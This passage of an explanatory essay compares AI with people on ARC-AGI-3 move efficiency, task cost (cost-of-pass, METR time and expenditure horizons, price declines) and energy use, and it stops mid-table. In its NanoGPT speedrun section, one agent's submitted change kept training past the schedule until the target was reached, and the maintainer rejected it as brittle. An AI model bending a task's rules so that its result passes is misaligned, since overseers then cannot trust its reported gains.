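If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the square, the last two would get 50% and 10%, and ARC Prize thought that half marks were too many for a system that needed twice as many moves as a person. (The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's scoring rules both give 115% as the maximum.)

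To save money, ARC Prize stops official runs on each level at five times the human median number of moves. In practice, a system that needs ten times the human moves for a level scores nothing on it, and the lowest score a completed level can get is about 4%.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, a system that plays the first two levels as efficiently as the human baseline and then stops scores 3/15, or 20%. A system that finishes all five levels but uses four times as many moves as the baseline scores about 6%. Many people would say the second system came closer to matching a human player, since it won the game. The scoring makes sense only if the aim is to measure how quickly a system learns.

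ARC Prize changed two of the rules soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rules, which used the second-best of ten first-time players as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why it switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the lowest number of moves impossible, so a baseline set by a very good player partly rewarded luck. Under the 100% cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall.

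A player who reaches the cap on the first four of five levels, then needs 12 moves on the last level against a baseline of 10, would score about 90% under a 100% cap and about 99.8% under the new one. A system can now score close to 100% without matching the baseline on every level. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and machines. All the leading models scored below 1% before and after the changes.

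### How good the human baseline is

"Humans can solve 100% of the environments", one of ARC Prize's main claims about the test, means that at least two people independently finished each game, out of about ten who tried. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco and published the results for 25 games. Together, these results cover 342 attempts, and players completed every level in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

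The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, which makes it harder to match than a median of everyone who tried. To score 100%, a system has to finish every game in about as few moves as the people who succeeded at it, and an average member of the public would fall well short of that. The scores below 1% in March 2026 therefore did not mean that the models were a hundred times worse than an ordinary person.

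### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the 55 semi-private games for about $26,000 in one set-up and 99.9% for about $19,000 in the other.

The difference lies in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and relays its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories. OpenAI had argued for using these features in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that in one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels with the two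 settings on. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had finished it.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the 99.9% score relied on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. This is a good reason not to rank Astra against other companies' models on that score, and ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for such rankings. It seems a weaker objection to a comparison with people. Human players can remember what they were thinking a move ago, which a model cannot do if the test makes it rely on its written notes. According to ARC Prize, the second harness supplies this memory but no hints about the games.

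Some other harnesses contain hints. Researchers at Duke University built one around the model Opus 4.6 while looking at three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize excludes such systems from its official leaderboard because their scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

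ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels, which control how much reasoning the model does before it moves. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
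| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

A higher score with o3-preview had cost 172 times as much, but here the runs with the most reasoning were the cheapest in both harnesses. This is probably because a model that thinks more wastes fewer moves, and each move adds the cost of having the model read the game again. The 99.9% result is the highest of six very similar results, so the differences within that column probably mean little.

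In the second set-up, at maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6%. It used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level, so it did better than the people by the test's own measure.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, expressed optimism that the new score would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. ARC Prize hypothesised that even when a machine finished a game, it would need many more moves than a person to explore it. That was true of programs that explore at random. But ARC Prize found that the leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. If so, counting completed levels would have led to much the same assessment of these models as counting moves did.

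### Why a system can win on moves and lose on price

A move counts only if it changes the state of the game, so reasoning, calls to other software and abandoned plans don't count. If one system spends $500 on reasoning and finishes a level in 10 moves, the human baseline, it scores 100%. Another that spends $1 and takes 20 moves scores 25%. A developer who cares only about the score should therefore pay for any amount of reasoning that saves a move.

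This still allows one kind of brute force. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. Such a program can search thousands of simulated routes without using any moves in the game. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as separate because its human players had no such tools, but a model can also try out plans in its ordinary reasoning. It can't search a game whose rules it hasn't worked out, though. It has to learn the rules from a small number of real moves, and no amount of computing power makes up for failing to learn them. The score rules out blind trying in the game itself, as intended, but allows as much search as a developer will pay for once the model knows how the game works.

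Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and they tried about nine games each. At the lower rate, that is $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. If 42% of attempts succeed, as on the published games, a finished game costs about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's price. The private games are harder, so people would probably finish fewer of them, and the true gap may be smaller. The successful players took a median of eight minutes. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* lists Astra's price as $50 per million output tokens, so $342 would buy nearly seven million tokens of text.

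Which of these comparisons matters depends on how expensive or hard to undo a move is outside the test. A chemist pays for every experiment, and a surgeon can't undo a cut, so a system that learns from few moves could be worth a large computing bill. If the job is clicking through unfamiliar software, extra clicks cost almost nothing, and an employer would look at the $342.

By ARC Prize's definition, a system counts as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn, "as efficiently as a human can". This sets a resource limit without naming the resource. Astra met the condition on these games if efficiency is measured in moves, but missed it by a factor of about ten if it is measured in money. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. It had said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove that, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike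 most of the real world. Chollet had said in the spring that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise on the Standard harness was rapid, from below 1% to 62.7% in under six months.

The same games look much harder when computing power and time are limited. In the 2026 Kaggle contest, an entry must play hidden games offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours, so it cannot use a model like Astra. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), from November, reports a score of 16.53 under those conditions.

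## The cost of AI work compared with human pay

GPT-6 Astra cost about ten times as much as the people it outplayed on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Employers are more likely to need people to repair software or update records than to play unfamiliar games. An AI may fail at half of such tasks, and someone may have to check its work. Whether it is cheaper than a person then depends on the spending limit you set and how you count the failures.

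### Cost per success

Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task on its own in many steps, costs c per attempt and succeeds with probability p. An operator who retries until it succeeds makes 1/p attempts on average, so the cost per success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

An agent that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $20 per success. If a person charges $30 for the same job, the agent looks cheaper. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, credits this measure to Erol and colleagues (2025), who call it cost-of-pass. They calculate it separately for each problem and assign the problem to a model or a qualified expert, whichever is cheaper.

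An average success rate can understate how many attempts the agent needs when some jobs are much harder than others. If the agent solves half of the jobs 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the easy jobs need about 1.1 attempts each and the hard ones need ten, for an average of about 5.6. An estimate based on the average success rate of 50% would be only two attempts per job.

The formula also assumes that the operator can tell, at no cost, when an attempt has succeeded. This is nearly true for someone with a good test suite, but otherwise a person has to look. If checking takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, each attempt costs $14 instead of $4, and each success costs $70, more than twice the person's fee. A manager might instead let the agent try once and hand the job to a person if it fails. This saves money only if

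$$c+r<pH$$

where r is the cost of checking and H is the person's fee. Here the left side is $14 and the right side is $6, so the manager should skip the agent. According to METR, GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, does similar accounting that includes expert review and the cost of having people redo bad work.

Mistakes that nobody catches can cost far more than the attempt. If an agent updates customer records correctly 95% of the time and each mistake costs $1,000 to fix, errors add an average of $50 to the cost of each attempt. METR notes that raising a success rate from 95% to 100% can be worth much more than raising it from 40% to 45%. Cost per success gives the opposite ranking, because it falls by 5% with the first improvement and 11% with the second.

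Finally, the seller may be charging less than the work costs to provide. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* calls the gap between what AI companies spend and what they earn an important dynamic in the industry. Much of that spending goes on future models and data centres, so the gap doesn't prove that any particular answer is sold at a loss. But if AI is cheaper than a person only because investors cover part of the bill, it may not stay cheaper.

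### Budgets large enough for scores to level off

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

METR wants to know the best performance a model can reach, so it sets token limits high enough for the success rate to stop rising. The time horizon therefore measures performance almost regardless of cost. METR's spending can also overstate the cost of that performance, because further spending adds nothing once the score levels off. METR spent just enough to reach that point for some models, but many times more than it needed for others.

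Early AI runs mostly cost little compared with wages. The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, quotes a calculation from METR's original paper that valued an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, based on a salary at Google. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the engineer would have. That leaves out the failed runs, but if half of the attempts fail and cost about the same, the cost per success doubles to less than a fifth of the engineer's. A bigger limitation is that models succeed mostly on the shorter tasks, so the figure is weak evidence about tasks near the limit of their ability.

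### The price of an hour's work

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that, in seven years, models had grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. If the cost of a task rises faster than its length, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they can complete longer tasks. Ord compared this to Formula 1, which shows what cars can do but not what is practical.

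He measured hourly cost, the cost of running a model on a task divided by the hours a person would need for it. His data came from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows the time horizon each model reached for a given amount of money. The human line is nearly straight because an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. The models' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten.

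Ord marked two points on each curve. The hourly cost is lowest at the "sweet spot". Spending 10% more extends the task length by more than 10% before this point and by less than 10% after it. At the saturation point, spending 10% more extends the task length by only 1%. At that rate, doubling the length would cost about a thousand times as much. Ord admitted that the definition of the saturation point was somewhat arbitrary, but few buyers would want to spend beyond that point.

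| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |

For GPT-5, a 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task about $240. The second task is less than three times as long but costs about 25 times as much.

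These prices are per attempt, and as Ord points out, an agent fails half the time on tasks at its full horizon. An attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task costs $525, so a success costs $1,050 on average, compared with $180 for the engineer.

Ord doubted the OpenAI figures. He was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models seemed so much more expensive than models from Anthropic and xAI, and noticed that METR seemed to have estimated their prices from those of the older o1. He thought the true costs might be several times lower. If they were a sixth of the listed costs, o3 would cost about as much as the engineer even at its full horizon.

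The chart is weaker evidence that hourly costs are rising over time than that the last stretch of a model's horizon is expensive. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this correlation weak but clear, and took it as moderate evidence of an exponential rise. But the chart covers only a few models, and he did not plot cost against release date. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Grok 4 came out about a year apart, and their lowest hourly costs are the same.

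### Longer tasks cost more for people too

In early 2026, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, replied with *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, which separates two reasons why a model might cost more to run. The model may be doing longer tasks, for which a person would also charge more, or it may be using more computation relative to what a person would cost. Only the second brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

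Suppose one model does one-hour tasks for $6 each and its successor does eight-hour tasks for $48 each. The cost per task is eight times higher, but both models cost 5% as much as an engineer paid $120 an hour. Redwood Research therefore proposes tracking AI cost as a fraction of human cost.

Ord's hourly cost is the cost of a task divided by its length, so he and Redwood Research are measuring nearly the same thing, but they disagree about how it has changed. Redwood Research suspects that the new models of 2025 mostly did longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost. It allows for exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it thinks probably relied on spending much more relative to human cost. For work that is easy to check, it expects a wide range of task lengths over which each doubling might take eight times the computation. The fraction of human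 cost would then quadruple with each doubling, so a model that starts at 5% would become more expensive than the engineer during the third doubling.

Redwood Research drew its charts with made-up numbers, so the charts illustrate its view but don't test it. A reader suggested a simple test, checking whether inference costs on METR's tasks double faster than time horizons do.

Fixed benchmarks offer a different check because their questions stay the same, so the cost of having people answer them hardly changes. If the best models cost more to run on them each year, spending on AI is rising relative to human pay. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores improved only about half as fast once the researchers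 held cost constant. Rising costs explained much less of the progress on competition mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. Ord's worry therefore fits the science questions well, while Redwood Research's account looks closer for software, which most of METR's tasks involve.

Even an expensive AI run can cost less than paying a person to do the same work. MirrorCode, a test in which models recreate existing programs without seeing their source code, includes tasks that would take an engineer weeks to months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, while many other programming benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 a task. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, $2,600 would pay an engineer for about 22 hours. If the program would take an engineer two weeks to write, the run cost about a quarter of the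 engineer's pay, although the best model solved only 56% of the tasks.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

A time horizon does not specify how much the machine may spend. In *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026), METR proposed giving a person and an agent the same budget to improve something measurable, such as the speed of a program. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which they achieve equal improvements. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

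The measure works only if the agent's returns diminish faster than the person's, which METR believes is usually true at present. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches may pick faster than a person at first, but it soon runs out of apples within reach, and running it again doesn't help. Calculating cost per success means assuming that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, so it can badly understate the cost of a job like this.

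METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

To estimate the cost of the human work, METR asked two prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors estimated that these took about 140 hours in total for a combined improvement of 9.8%, or 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every contribution, then raised its estimates by 58% because it had underestimated the effort behind the six records. Both methods came to roughly 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

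METR's average of 24 hours per record may be much too low. One contributor said he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR's figure leaves out. Spread over his 18 records, that would add about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each over five days, along with 32 graphics processors for experiments. Timings vary from run to run, so METR re-ran the solutions that the agents reported as faster. The speedups from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only random variation, so both models got an expenditure horizon of zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which METR compares to one or two human contributions.

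| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, so the dollar figures are very rough. Both models still do far better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

METR's accounting is also less favorable to the agents. Experiments made up between 70% and 90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks many of these experiments were wasteful. Its price for human work leaves out computing, though the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR argues that cheaper experiments would not raise the horizons much, because the agents were running out of ideas.

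The quality of the work counts against the agents. The maintainer of the speedrun would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others as brittle, including one that kept training past the schedule until the model reached the target. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

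Even Opus 4.8's $3,300 is a small fraction of the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people have put into the speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were already out. METR also compared agents working alone with people working alone. A person who knows when to use an agent might beat both, although METR cites an earlier study in which people sometimes did worse with AI help.

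On this evidence, whether AI met the human-cost standard depended on the budget. At $500 for the speedrun, Opus 4.8 was probably the better buy, but at $50,000 a person was. If agents one day do better at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the measure can no longer be calculated.

### How fast a given score gets cheaper

Every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, so he was looking at what each new ability cost at first. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of a given ability then falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because its tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year.

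Epoch AI roughly estimates that, overall, the cost of having AI do the same job falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It gives the example of an AI that can copy a complicated program for $50,000. At the faster rate, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

Gundlach and colleagues arrived at the same range with more data. They calculated what each model's benchmark run would have cost by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price on the market, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

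$$\log(\text{cost})=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score})+\beta_2 t$$

where the logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, and t is time. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which cost changes for a fixed score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, cost fell between fivefold and tenfold a year. The fall was almost half as large when they included every model.

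The rate of decline varied widely around the average, from 31-fold a year for the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores to only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and to competition, which forces sellers to accept lower profits. Sellers can cut their profit margins only so far, so the part of the decline that comes from competition can't continue indefinitely.

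Other measurements of the cheapest way to reach a given score show costs falling faster. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, who found that costs on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The LessWrong post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports that rate, which is about 64-fold a year, on two programming benchmarks.

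*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides the main evidence for a much slower decline. Zhu combined thousands of posted prices with benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a token changed at constant capability between January 2025 and July 2026. The price fell by about 40% a year, a factor of only 1.7, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Sellers barely changed the prices of existing models. The whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, and there was no decline from January to July 2026.

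Much of the difference probably comes from which models each study follows. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, as a national price index would, while Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues concentrate on the cheapest ways to reach a score. The cheapest adequate model is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to replace a person with a machine. The choice of models can't explain the whole difference, though, because even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the other studies found. Zhu also used list prices, and large customers often negotiate discounts.

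People pay for finished tasks rather than tokens, and Zhu's data did not establish any decline in the cost per finished task. This is only weak evidence that the cost did not fall, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Zhu accepts that the data cannot test the thirteenfold estimate.

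Possible contamination of the benchmarks is a more troubling problem for all of these studies. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose questions models may have seen in training. Leaving those six out hardly changed which models ranked highest, but under one of Zhu's methods it removed more than half of the measured price decline. Epoch AI has a related concern about small models trained to imitate larger ones, because these small models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. The cost of ordinary work may therefore be falling more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

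### How long the gap lasts

The larger o3 run on ARC-AGI-1 cost about 900 times as much per puzzle as the $5 people were paid. If the cost fell by a factor of f each year, the gap would last ln 900 / ln f years, where f is the annual rate from each study.

| Source of the rate | Fall in cost per year | Years to close a 900-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, tokens at constant capability | 1.7-fold | 13 |
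| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | 4.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10-fold | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI, five benchmarks | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| Two programming benchmarks | 64-fold | 1.6 |

The gap closed between December 2025 and February 2026, after 12 to 14 months, sooner than it would have at any of these rates.

Part of the explanation may be that the larger o3 run was inefficient. Its last 12 percentage points multiplied the cost by about 170, from $27 a puzzle, because extra computation was by then adding little to o3's score. A new model that gained those 12 points at $27 a puzzle would eliminate the 170-fold difference in one step. If costs then fell five- to tenfold a year, the remaining gap between $27 and $5 would close in about 9 to 13 months. Developers' practice on this kind of puzzle probably helped too.

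A very expensive result can become cheap quickly if most of the money went on a small final improvement. The cost may fall more slowly if the job itself requires a lot of output. Redwood Research gives the example of a software project, where a model has to write at least a concise version of the code, whereas it could in principle give a numerical answer to a mathematics problem in a single token.

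The comparison also depends on which human price is used. If people are paid $20 an hour instead of the $5 fee, o3 cost about 27,000 times as much as a person, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle, still cost three times as much. If AI costs fell between fivefold and thirteenfold a year, closing the remaining gap would take another five to eight months.

### How many agents the chips could run

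Even when AI is cheaper than a person, a limited supply of AI chips can keep it from replacing many people. In an October 2026 report for Epoch AI, Jason Li estimated that the chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. He based the estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model and its working data while it runs. Epoch AI's summary said the build-out could support more agents than the United States has workers.

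Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Cheaper inference also lets the same chips do more work. Caseymilkweed estimated that there was enough computation to automate about 1% of knowledge workers in 2025 and would be enough for all of them by 2027, assuming that costs fall tenfold a year. If costs fell only at Zhu's rate and nobody added chips, the same increase would take nine years.

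None of these numbers is a count of jobs that AI could take over. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 7 million digital workers, but warned against concluding that 7 million people were about to lose their jobs, since people could do many tasks that AI could not, however much computation it used. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

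Brute force also uses up this capacity faster. If each of o3's 1,024 samples per problem took as much memory as one agent, chips that could run 33 million to 171 million agents could work on only about 32,000 to 167,000 problems at a time. If many employers wanted to use brute force at once, they would bid up the price of the chips, and the cost measured in a single demonstration would be lower than what they would have to pay.

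## Energy and computing power compared with the human brain

Some people prefer to compare brains and machines by energy use, because prices depend partly on what sellers charge. Brute force tends to look especially bad on this measure, because a brain runs on about 20 watts and a machine that matches it may need many racks of processors. But the size of the gap depends on what you count on each side, and some of the most popular figures are wrong or compare unlike things.

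### Twenty watts

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which something uses energy, so comparing the power of a brain and a machine leaves out how long each one works. Energy, measured in watt-hours (Wh), is power multiplied by time. A student's brain running at 20 watts uses 180 Wh over the nine hours of the two Mathematical Olympiad papers. A machine that draws 2,000 watts for six minutes has a hundred times the brain's power but uses only slightly more energy, 200 Wh.

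The 20-watt figure for the brain's power consumption is fairly well supported. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, gives the same figure and notes that the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but 20% of its metabolic load. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* estimates that an adult brain uses about 415 kilocalories a day, which also works out to 20 watts. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses a lower figure of 12 watts, which would change the comparisons below by less than a factor of two.

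At a constant 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in its first twenty years. This figure is approximate because a newborn's brain runs on about 6 watts and a young child's uses more than an adult's. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, found that at its childhood peak the brain takes 43% of the energy the body needs each day. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* puts the peak at about age four or five.

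Most of the brain's energy use has little to do with the task at hand. *The restless brain* (Raichle, 2015) reports that changes in brain activity often add less than 5% to what the brain uses at rest, and Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) gives a similar figure from a recent review. Over the nine hours of the Olympiad, a student's brain would therefore use at most about 9 Wh more than at rest.

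### What to count

A brain needs a body to keep it alive. According to *Energetic Constraints*, the brain's 415 kilocalories a day are 23% of what an adult uses, which would put the whole body at about 87 watts. Sustaining a worker also takes energy during sleep, weekends and childhood. At a constant 87 watts, someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years and retires at 60 would use about 46 MWh by retirement, or 570 Wh for each hour of work.

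Some comparisons also count the energy used by a person's way of life. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated his own AI use in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink), and his figures imply that an average American household uses about 11 MWh of electricity a year.

| What counts on the human side | Energy per hour of work |
|---|---|
| The extra energy the brain uses for a task | 1 Wh or less |
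| The brain | 20 Wh |
| The whole body | about 90 Wh |
| The whole body from birth to retirement, divided by hours worked | about 570 Wh |
| An average American household's electricity during that hour | about 1,250 Wh |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand, although the person does the same work in both. (The household figure also covers everyone who lives there.)

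The machine's total can grow in the same way, depending on whether it covers only the processors or also the servers that hold them, the data centre's cooling and a share of the energy used in training. According to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took over 1,000 MWh. That is nearly 300 times what a brain uses in twenty years. But if the model gives a billion answers, training adds only about 1 Wh per answer.

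Training runs have grown since GPT-3. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation in the largest runs grows fourfold a year. Chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). If both figures are right, the energy used by the largest run nearly triples every year.

A fair comparison of AI with the human brain has to count similar things on both sides. It could compare a trained model at work with an adult at work, or also include the model's training and the adult's upbringing. Without a consistent rule, someone can make the machine look wasteful by comparing a data centre and its training run with a brain alone, or get the opposite result by comparing a single chip with a household.

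### The AlphaGo match

A popular claim about the 2016 Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol is that the machine drew one megawatt, 50,000 times as much power as Lee's brain. In an early source for the claim, the blog post *Another Way Of Looking At Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, Mattheij assumed that the program ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors at 200 watts each. His assumptions give a total of only 440 kilowatts, or 22,000 times the power of Lee's brain.

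The processor counts are doubtful too. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* attributes them to The Economist. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gives 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, figures from a paper published before the match. Other estimates of the total power include 300 kilowatts, from Kaushik Roy of Purdue University, quoted in *AI needs power, lots of it* (Malik, 2018), and 200 kilowatts, from a research project's web page, *research concept*.

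DeepMind's account describes different hardware. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the version that beat Lee used 48 of Google's TPU chips, spread over many machines. The version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui a few months earlier used the 176 graphics processors. A chart in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) shows a rated power of about 10,000 for the Lee version and over 40,000 for the Fan version. The unit is watts, judging by Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data*.

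Ten kilowatts is 500 times a brain's power, a hundredth of the popular ratio of 50,000. This is the hardware's rated power, not its measured draw during the match. That is about 210 watts per TPU, while Google's slides in *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* rate the first TPU at 75 watts, so DeepMind probably included part of the servers. The chart may still leave out ordinary processors that helped with the search. If the match version also used 1,202 of these, at the 145 watts that Google's slides give for a standard server chip, they would add about 174 kilowatts and bring the ratio to roughly 9,000. A ratio of 500 for the specialised hardware therefore has reasonable support, but the ratio for the whole system is uncertain, and 50,000 has no good source.

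The gap soon narrowed. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs in one machine when it beat the version of AlphaGo that used 48. At 210 watts each, four TPUs would draw about 840 watts, roughly 40 times a brain's power, though newer chips may have had a different power rating.

Mattheij compared the match to a race between a runner and a Formula 1 car. He thought winning on equal energy would be a much more important achievement, partly because it would require a far better understanding of how people play Go. That reason looks weaker after AlphaGo Zero, which removed most of the energy gap without studying any human games. In chess, by Mattheij's account, a program called Pocket Fritz played as well as Deep Blue on a mobile phone in 2009, using roughly as much energy as a human. This was twelve years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and few people would say that computers only caught up with humans at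 chess in 2009.

### From a chat prompt to a coding session

In 2025, Google calculated that a median text prompt to its Gemini models used 0.24 Wh. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. The figure is for ordinary chat, but an AI agent may call a model dozens of times to complete one request.

Hausfather worked out what this meant for his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used 3.2 billion tokens. Only about 0.4% of these tokens were text the model wrote. About 96% came from the agent re-reading its earlier context at each step, which takes much less energy per token than reading new text.

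Anthropic does not publish the energy its models use per token, so The Climate Brink applied three published methods of converting tokens into electricity. The central estimate was about 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for the eight weeks, with a range of 70 to 330. That comes to about 150 Wh per prompt (60 to 290) and 600 Wh for a median session (250 to 1,200). The energy used for re-reading is a large source of uncertainty, and Hausfather varied it from 1% to 25% of the energy for reading new text.

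He is also a heavy user by his own account. He cites a lower estimate, by Simon Couch, of 41 Wh for a median Claude Code session, but those sessions involved about 24 model calls, while his own involved more than a hundred.

| AI use | Electricity | A brain could run for | A whole body could run for |
|---|---|---|---|
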